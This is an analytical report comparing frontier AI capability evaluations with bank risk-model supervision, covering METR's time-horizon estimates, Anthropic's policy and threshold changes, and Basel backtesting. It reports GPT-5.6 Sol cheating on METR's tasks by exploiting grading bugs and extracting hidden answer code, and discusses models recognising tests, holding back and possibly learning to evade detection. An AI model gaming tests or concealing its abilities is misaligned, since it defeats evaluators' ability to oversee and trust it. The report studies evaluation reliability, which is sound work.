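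METR's measurements become less reliable as models improve, because few of its tasks are long enough to challenge the best ones. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR treats any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Adding longer tasks is slow. In a reply quoted in the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR describes a new set of long tasks that models had partly mastered before it was finished.

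### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR ran its tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested with its usual agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or breaking the task's rules. In one task, Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

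METR then calculated the horizon in three ways, using the same runs each time.

| Treatment of attempts to cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original data. At that rate, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

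Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, with three honest successes, four honest failures and three cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if METR discards the cheating attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. In practice, discarding cheating attempts also left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that reveal the most about a strong model.

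METR's standard rule is to record a failure when a model steals the answer, because the model has not done the task. This may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success usually overstates ability, but if the threshold concerns cyberattacks, breaking into the test is some evidence of the relevant skill.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it had to rely partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had produced and supplied. Those scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and METR concluded on that basis that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

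### How much the analysis matters

Even without cheating, the time horizon depends on modelling choices that have no single right answer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests several of these choices, focusing mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR had estimated at 12 hours.

| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
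| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in the estimated task lengths | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, but possibly by nothing or by 60% |

The second change improves the model's record but shortens its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by falling slowly throughout. Without them, the best-fitting curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

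The drop to 7 hours comes almost entirely from a handful of public AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 did very well on these, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that a few tasks can have a large effect on the result. It considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

Most of the reasonable alternatives would have lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. METR had no obvious reason to prefer low figures, but a developer close to a threshold would have one, and it could defend any of these choices.

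The trend in METR's time horizons is much more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. Banks' estimates of default had the same weakness, and capability thresholds, like capital requirements, depend on the level of the estimate rather than its trend.

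Hours are also an uneven measure of AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take people with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

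METR's newer tasks depend more on human judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Such tasks are closer to real research than bug fixing is, but different graders may score them differently, giving teams another reason to disagree.

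### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

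The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

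Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR pointed out that one of the five never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one blank. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

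METR, which received only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But following up only with people who gave one kind of answer can bias a result even without pressure. Suppose two of the five and two of the 11 who answered "unlikely" had misread the question. By contacting only the five, Anthropic would correct the errors that made the model look more capable but not those that made it look less capable. The label above the question may have biased the result in the same direction, since it referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

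Surveys of staff can also exaggerate what a model can do. In *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters doubt a developer's report that its heaviest users felt about twice as productive, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR distrusts such surveys partly because of its own experiments on programmers' productivity. So the 16 opinions were weak support for Anthropic's answer, but the survey's flaws do not establish that the answer was too low.

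METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a whole field. A developer deciding whether to release a new model does not have evidence from months of public use.

Anthropic's other arguments have fared better. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the company's report on Opus 4.6 "generally clearly represented".

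### Two estimates of faster research

METR also objected that ruling out full automation of research was not enough, because progress could still speed up dramatically if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic's current policy partly covers this case with its test for a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and METR each published an estimate related to that threshold. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. About six weeks later, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports both figures and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who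 thinks the threshold "has already been crossed".

The two estimates could both be right. "At least 1.5" includes 2, and if progress has doubled but AI is responsible for only 60% of the increase, AI alone has sped progress up 1.6 times. But METR's range runs from well below the threshold of 2 to well above it, so reasonable people could use it to support either finding.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data about how Anthropic trains its models, but the extra access did not eliminate the uncertainty. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

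### Missed abilities and recognised tests

Two teams can also get different results because one is better at eliciting a model's abilities. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, which METR uses to choose the agent software and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the main tests and checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish.

The choice of agent software is disputed. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from the developers' own software, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which METR was leaving out of its tests. METR has since listed both among its options. An outside team may still know less than the developer about getting the best from a model, so an independent score is not necessarily more accurate.

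Developers differ in how thoroughly they test. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives nine companies grades from a panel of seven experts. It credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of research ability, while xAI's evaluations had no data on that ability. For risk assessment as a whole, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the highest grade, a C+, and four companies received an F. The panel graded companies' practices from public documents and survey responses, and did not retest the models to check the companies' results.

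The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. METR saw Sol frequently reason about its test environment. Cheating tends to raise a model's score, while holding back when it recognises a test would lower it. Both errors may occur in the same evaluation.

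A model that behaves better in tests is not always more reassuring. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and METR took some comfort from OpenAI's ability to detect it. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Repeating the same tests could not show whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the difference.

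### Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for tendencies such as flattery, self-preservation and helping people misuse them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

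The exercise showed that competitors can test each other's models, but it measured how the models tend to behave, not whether they had crossed a capability threshold. Each company also used its own tests, so the exercise did not produce two measurements of the same thing. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact "apples-to-apples" comparisons, since it knew its own models better and had different access to them.

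Some of the results show why such comparisons are difficult. In one set of tests, OpenAI replayed tricks people had developed against particular models, so a different model could pass and still have weaknesses nobody had looked for. In another, the Claude models seemed to do worse than OpenAI's o3, but did about as well once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI concluded that more standardised tests would make future exercises easier, and named the US and British government institutes as bodies that could help.

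METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a different kind of exercise, which METR ran in those two months. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on the industry.

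This let one team look at four developers, which is closer to what a supervisor does than anything in the 2025 exercise. But METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and any of them could leave without the public knowing. If a bank with unusually low estimates could quietly withdraw from a benchmarking exercise, the published spread would be too narrow. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

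### What a benchmarking exercise would need

None of these exercises had several teams answer the same threshold question about the same model.

| Exercise | Models | Teams | Same threshold question | Spread between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | One | One, with three scoring rules | Yes | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Several | Two, with different tests | No | No |
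| METR's pilot, 2026 | Four developers' models | One | No | No |
| Speed of research at Anthropic, 2026 | Several | Two, with different methods | Roughly | Two estimates, published separately |

In a proper exercise, the developer and several outside teams would each assess the same fixed version of a model without seeing one another's results. A model already on the market would be the easiest to start with, because the developer would have fewer secrets to protect. METR says a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, so teams working in parallel could finish evaluations of software tasks in a reasonable time. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would take longer, because it requires specialists and sometimes laboratory trials.

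The teams would also need to measure the same thing. Banks can compare their estimates of the probability of default because they share a definition of default, but developers have no equivalent shared definition. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's Critical threshold can require progress five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's requires a doubling. If AI tripled the speed of progress, Anthropic's model could be over its threshold while OpenAI's model was still under its own. OpenAI's threshold also requires the faster progress to last "several months" and refers to a "generational" improvement, and the post objects that the framework defines neither term.

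The post proposes that a developer should stop when METR's 50% time horizon for its model passes two months, or about 350 working hours. Every developer would then face the same test, but METR's results for Sol suggest the measurement is not yet good enough. Under the standard rule, Sol's time horizon was far below 350 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave a confidence interval from 13 hours to more than 30 times the proposed limit.

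Each team should answer with a probability, not just a yes or no. Five teams might put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 60%. As yes-or-no answers, these would be four noes and one yes, and the developer could say that most experts agree with it. The probabilities show that one of the four was close to saying yes. They also give the public some idea of how much a developer's finding depends on who made it.

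A second round could identify why the teams disagreed. All the teams could first score the same recorded attempts, which would isolate differences in scoring, such as how they treat cheating. They could then run the same tasks with their own prompts and agent software, to measure how much elicitation affects the results. The Basel Committee did something similar when it recalculated banks' value-at-risk using the same data period for every bank. As with banks, close agreement would not prove that the teams were right, especially if they all used the same tasks.

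### Whether developers understate on purpose

No study comparable to the research on banks shows that AI developers deliberately understate their models' abilities. The lack of such a study does not rule this out, because researchers do not have the kind of data that made the bank studies possible. The survey of Anthropic's staff had features that could have biased the answer downwards, but METR did not find that anyone intended this.

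The German study worked because some estimates affected a bank's capital and others, for the same companies, did not. An AI equivalent would compare a developer's tests of its own models with the same tests of competitors' models, whose results cannot trigger the developer's safeguards. An independent team would test both sets of models to provide a benchmark. Because a developer knows its own model best, it should be able to get better performance from that model than from a competitor's. If its own models repeatedly scored lower in its tests than the independent team's results implied, that would be hard to attribute to a lack of testing skill.

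Researchers could also look for scores that cluster just below a threshold. Suppose developers set a limit of 80% before testing, and 20 of the 100 later scores fell between 75% and 80% but only four between 80% and 85%. Models' abilities would be unlikely to bunch just below the limit by chance. Researchers would need every score, including those from unfinished versions of a model and from tests the developer later dropped, and proof of when the developer set each limit. Individual test scores would provide many more observations than a developer's few final findings.

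The most revealing records would probably show how many prompts the testers tried, how much computing they used, and when and why they stopped. Researchers could then check whether testers stopped earlier when a model was close to a threshold, or when a competitor had just released something better. These pressures would be comparable to thin capital in the bank studies. Developers hold nearly all of these records, and few outsiders have seen even a summary. In the staff survey, METR could spot the one-sided follow-up only because Anthropic had disclosed that five people first answered differently.

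## Approving the method of measurement and controlling changes to it

A bank needs its supervisor's approval before it uses a model to set its capital requirement, and again before it makes a material change to the model. Both rules make the bank commit to a method before it sees the results, so it has less chance to pick the method that gives the lowest requirement. AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and can change them when they already have a good idea of what a new model can do.

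### The conditions on a bank's model

Approval comes with conditions on how the bank runs the model. Under the "use test", the bank must rely on the same ratings in its own business, such as when deciding whether to lend and how much. If it rates a weak company as strong so that it can hold less capital, it also risks lending that company too much and losing money.

The use test is fairly loose, because a bank can have good reasons to use different figures for different purposes. A one-year probability of default (PD), for instance, isn't enough to price a ten-year loan. The German banks that charged more interest on loans with lower PDs had to pass a use test, but their supervisors couldn't see the interest rates.

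Staff who did not build the model must validate it before the bank first uses it and regularly afterwards. They check, for example, whether it ranks borrowers correctly and whether its predictions have matched actual defaults. US regulators call this kind of critical review "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validators need expertise, independence and standing in the organisation. Without standing, the head of trading can overrule a validator who has correctly identified a flaw. Internal auditors then check whether the builders and validators followed the rules.

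The bank also has to sort changes to the model by importance. It needs permission for material changes but only has to report the rest. Without this control, a bank could get approval for a cautious model and then relax it in small steps.

### How JPMorgan halved its reported risk

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The office exceeded the bank's limit on its value-at-risk four days in a row. On January 30 it switched to a new value-at-risk model, which appeared to halve the figure immediately, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*.

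Suppose the limit was $100 million and the old model put the risk at $110 million. The new model would put it at $55 million, so the traders could increase their positions by 80% without going over the limit. The real traders did add to their positions, according to the advocacy group Demos. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

The unit had a reason for the change, since its analysts had concluded that the old model was too conservative. But *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says the unit "hurriedly adopted" the new model while over both its own limit and the bank's. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) quotes the passage and adds that the unit's staff often attacked the accuracy of risk measures and proposed changes that would lower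 them. If they had only been trying to improve the model, they would probably also have found some errors that understated risk.

JPMorgan soon discovered that it had implemented the new model badly and went back to the old one. Demos says the best practice is to run a new model beside the old one for several months. Doing so would have given the bank time to find the mistake before anyone relied on the lower figure.

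JPMorgan was already required to get approval for the change from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, but it went ahead without it. The bank set these limits itself, so it could also end a breach more easily by raising the limit, and it sometimes did. A bank can't change the 8% capital minimum, but an AI developer can change its own capability threshold.

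### The current US guidance

In April 2026 US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should control the risk of faulty models. The new guidance still recommends validation, monitoring and clear responsibilities, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. The accounting firm KPMG points out that regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The capital rules separately require approval for models used to set capital requirements.

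The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes its changes to 15 years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. The Federal Reserve wants banks to match their controls to the risk of each model. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies have not yet decided how to check these systems, and plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

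### What inspectors found in approved models

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2016 it launched a review of the models those banks were already using to calculate their capital requirements. Its inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The inspections ran from 2017 to 2019, according to an ECB newsletter (2021).

The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them serious. The table shows how often inspectors found at least one serious problem.

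| What inspectors examined | At least one serious finding |
|---|---|
| PDs for households and small firms | 67% of investigations |
| Loss given default (LGD) for households and small firms | 95% of investigations |
| PDs and LGDs for larger companies and financial institutions | 96% of investigations |
| Value-at-risk methods | About 60% of investigations |
| Models of defaults and rating changes in trading portfolios | Just over 80% of banks |

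Supervisors had already approved these models, so approval did not guarantee quality. In about one in seven of the models for households and small firms, the bank had calculated its average default rate from less than five years of data. The ECB says some findings arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently or given banks too little guidance.

The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but with restrictions. It prepared 253 legally binding decisions, and 74% contained at least one "limitation", which restricts how the bank may use a model or changes its output. For example, a supervisor can require a bank to raise its estimates by a fixed amount until it has corrected a flaw. Banks typically had 12 to 18 months to correct their models, and the limitations protected capital in the meantime.

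The ECB estimated that these limitations, together with the model changes it approved, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The banks' ratios of common equity to risk-weighted assets would fall by an average of 0.71 percentage points. That drop is slightly more than the width of one band in the Basel limits on paying out earnings, so it would put a bank already in its buffer under a tighter limit. Some limitations add a margin for uncertainty, so the 12% does not directly measure how far banks had understated their risks. But correcting the errors would have changed the total less if they had been too high as often as too low.

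The ECB also checked the procedures around the models at 55 banks and found 639 departures from its reading of the rules. The largest group, 132, concerned how banks used the models. Two-thirds of the banks left their capital estimates out of some internal processes, such as collecting debts or spotting borrowers in trouble. Some had validators who were not independent enough, and some had no formal way to decide which changes were material.

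The ECB thinks these procedures affect risk-weighted assets less than banks' modelling choices do, though it says it cannot demonstrate this. Committees, validation teams and change logs are the easiest parts of bank supervision to copy for AI, but there is reason to be cautious about doing so because there is little direct evidence of how much they improve banks' risk figures.

### A repair programme in its eleventh year

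The EBA began a wider programme in February 2016 to make banks' modelling methods more alike. It wrote common rules on when a borrower counts as in default and on how to estimate PDs and LGDs, and banks were supposed to finish most of the changes by January 1, 2022.

By September 2025 many important models complied, but others still needed material changes or approval. Supervisors expected some portfolios to comply only during 2026. The EBA attributes the delay partly to the "long and sequential nature" of approval. A bank must rebuild and validate the model before the supervisor can inspect it and decide whether to approve it. In some cases supervisors had finished their inspection but had not yet given final permission.

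While a bank waits for approval, it keeps using the old model even if the new one is more accurate, so change control delays improvements as well as attempts to lower the figures. For banks this delay is tolerable, because borrowers default for much the same reasons from year to year and a supervisor can add a margin to an outdated estimate. Different banks' estimates of the probability of default have also moved closer together since the programme began, so the programme may have had some effect.

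### Anthropic's lapses in 2024

A developer can rewrite its own rules if it finds them inconvenient. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed four lapses, and at the same time it published a new version of the policy.

| First policy | What Anthropic did | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Finished the latest tests three days late | Test every six months |
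| Use specified tasks to test whether a model can work autonomously | Substituted tasks it considered better | No tests specified in advance |
| Show that a model would stay below the threshold even if scaled up six times | Did not design the tests in one area to show this | Give informal estimates of how abilities will grow |
| Spend a set share of computing power on elicitation | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Match the effort expected of an attacker |

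None of these lapses was dramatic, and outsiders might not have learned of them if Anthropic had not published them. Anthropic also had sensible reasons for the changes. It said that testing every three months led its teams to focus on running tests often rather than improving them, and that nobody could yet predict a sixfold margin with confidence. It also began tracking gaps in elicitation.

Still, the new requirements were mostly looser or less specific than the ones Anthropic had missed, and Anthropic decided on the changes itself. A bank that found a validation rule impractical would have to persuade its supervisor to change it, and the supervisor would have less to gain from agreeing. Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance, but an outside supervisor might have put better tracking first.

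### Thresholds reworded in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research changed twice in the five months after the company rewrote its policy. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. This is harder to meet because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce progress twice as fast.

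In July Anthropic changed the wording again to cover a case in which AI speeds up research but other things slow it down. Suppose capabilities normally advance by 10 points a year, and a chip shortage would cut that to 5, but using AI to do research keeps it at 10. Progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but under the July wording the threshold is not crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before.

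Anthropic's reason is that it wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. The objection is that the same AI could push progress well above the old rate once the shortage ended. A developer using this threshold might then cross it without its model getting any better.

The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons changed in May.

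| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps people make and use the weapon | Replaces a scarce, world-leading specialist |
| Example of the people it helps | A moderately resourced team with expert support | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

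Under the new wording, a model that saves a team months of work but cannot replace the expert the team lacks would not cross the threshold, though it could have crossed the old one. The new threshold also covers a case the old one might not have covered, in which a model replaces the expert in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19. In its change log, Anthropic says only that the revision tracks the threat better, not whether any existing model would get a different result.

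These revisions may all be improvements. Anthropic admits that the research threshold has been hard to define, and a company that learns its definition is wrong should correct it. But by autumn METR estimated that AI progress was running at about twice its earlier speed, so small changes in wording could determine whether Anthropic's models were over the threshold. A developer in that position has the same reason to prefer one definition that JPMorgan's traders had to prefer one model.

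### Whether the old policy distorted the measurements

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy mainly because a single careful company cannot keep the whole industry safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a further reason related to measurement. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause or slow its work if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions.

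Karnofsky's account is unusually direct testimony that the people who do the measuring come under pressure when a result would trigger burdensome consequences. It is consistent with the studies in which banks with little capital reported lower risks. But Karnofsky was also defending the new policy, and so had a reason to emphasise the faults of the old one.

Williams and Freund assess the rewrite from outside Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first they disliked it, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. They came to view it more favourably because they doubted that Anthropic would have kept that commitment, and because the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They also welcome the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

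Their main remaining objections are that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They also note that the rewrite dropped the entry-level research threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold.

Removing the penalty for a high reading makes it easier to report one honestly, but it also weakens the response to that reading. Capital rules compromise by increasing penalties in steps. A bank that falls just below the top of its buffer may still pay out 60% of its earnings, so admitting a slightly lower ratio is unpleasant but not ruinous. A safety framework could have similar steps, starting with tighter monitoring, then limiting access to vetted customers, and requiring a pause only as the last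 step.

### What developers could adopt now

Before assessing each model, a developer could write a test plan that sets out the tasks, the number of attempts, how to count refusals and cheating, and the score that would count as crossing the threshold. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was treated, so a developer that decides this after seeing the results can choose which figure to report.

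Anthropic tried something close to this and gave it up in 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the best tests change too often for its board to approve them beforehand. This is a good argument against fixing tests for years, but a weaker one against a plan that lasts a few weeks and covers one model. The developer could still add tests during that time, as long as it also reported the results of the planned ones. It could also deposit the plan with an outside body, so that it could later prove when the plan was written.

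Running old and new methods side by side should be easier for developers than for banks. A bank may need months of market movements to compare two trading models, but a developer can usually run two sets of questions on the same AI model within days. OpenAI did this in effect when it replaced two of its biology tests and reported that GPT-6 Astra was also far below the old thresholds. Developers could do the same when they reword a threshold's definition, by reporting for one period whether their models crossed the old threshold, the new one or both. Comparing old and new tests would not help much if the old test had become so easy that every model passed it.

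Developers already give some notice of changes and some reasons for them. Anthropic publishes each new policy by the day it takes effect, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Having to explain a change seems to have some effect. Karnofsky writes that when his colleagues considered changing the company's safeguards, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report. But the public learns of a change only after the company has decided on it. A few weeks' notice would let critics object before the decision is final, and a ban on changing a threshold during an assessment would remove the worst temptation, which is to adjust the threshold to suit the result.

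An internal audit team would check whether the company had followed these rules. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a team that reports to the board and can see confidential information. They found little evidence that current outside checks cover developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy does provide for an outside review of its procedures about once a year, but the reviewers do not judge whether the company's conclusions are right.

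Audits of the AI models themselves give the most direct evidence of danger, but Gomez and colleagues think they are also the most expensive, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of who made a decision, and whether they followed the procedure, stay useful for longer. Such an auditor could have noticed that Anthropic contacted only the five employees whose survey answers suggested a more capable model, and would not have needed to know much about AI research to see the problem. Skilled auditors could still be scarce, since the ECB found that even some large banks had too few.

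A use test for AI would compare a developer's safety findings with its business decisions. Suppose a company tells its safety committee that a model cannot do the work of a junior researcher, but has budgeted for the model to replace half of its junior researchers next year. An auditor should ask whether the safety finding or the budget is right. A budget is better evidence of a model's abilities than advertising, which may exaggerate them. Developers could also be required to run safety tests with agent software at least as good as the software they sell. A use test would reveal much less about biological weapons, because no legitimate part of the business depends on knowing how well a model can help someone make one.

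### Approval in years, models in months

Formal approval is much harder to transfer to AI evaluations. Supervisors took up to five years to approve all of a German bank's models, and the EBA's repairs have taken more than ten years. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI releases at about 110 days, so 16 releases could go by in five years, and the models might all pass a test by the time a supervisor approved it.

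A supervisor could instead approve the developer's process for choosing tests, and review individual tests only when a change was material. The developer would need permission to change a threshold or how it treats cheating, but could add harder questions freely. Supervisors would have to answer within weeks, so they would need permanent staff who already knew the developer's methods. They would also have to define "material" tightly, because a developer could otherwise lower its scores through a series of changes that were each too small to need permission.

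Approving a process is a weaker check than approving a model, because a supervisor can run data through a bank's approved formula and check the results, while a sound process for choosing tests can still produce a poor test. The ECB's review also suggests that approval can create unwarranted confidence. If a developer could say that a public authority had approved its methods, customers and politicians might trust its findings too much.

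The ECB's limitations suggest a better way to handle delay. When a bank's estimate was doubtful, the ECB could impose a cautious figure immediately and let the bank argue for a lower one later. An AI supervisor could likewise require the safeguards for the next threshold until the developer had shown that its new test was sound. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it treated Astra as High in biology while leaving the question open for further laboratory studies. Under such a rule, a slow review would delay the developer and cost it money, so the developer would have a reason to propose tests that a supervisor could check quickly.

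## Checking measurements against what later happens

A supervisor approves a bank's model before knowing how good its forecasts will be, but a year later can count how many were wrong. Bankers call this comparison of predictions with actual results backtesting. For trading risk, the number of wrong forecasts directly affects how much capital the bank needs.

### The 1996 rule

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the test. Each day the bank states its value-at-risk for the next day, and any larger loss is a breach. An accurate model averages 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days (about a year), or 1% of days. The supervisor assigns the bank to a zone based on its number of breaches, and more breaches mean a higher multiplier for converting value-at-risk into required capital.

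| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

If the value-at-risk used to set capital is $100 million, the bank must hold $300 million in the green zone, $340 million after five breaches and $400 million after ten.

At five breaches, the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.4, which is about enough to correct the error. Five breaches in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If trading results follow the bell curve, the loss a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days, and 3 × 1.14 is about 3.4. The higher multiplier therefore brings capital back to roughly what an accurate model would have required. Under the current rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the multiplier starts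 at 1.5 but still rises by a third at ten breaches.

### How often the test is wrong

If each day's result is independent of the others, the chance of exactly k breaches is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

Here p is the model's true breach rate, and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 0.01, so the chance of no breaches is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. Adding the chances of one to four breaches brings the total to 89.2%. An accurate model therefore has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck.

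The next table also gives the results for worse models. Its second column shows how far the value-at-risk is below the correct figure, assuming a bell curve.

| True breach rate | Understatement | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

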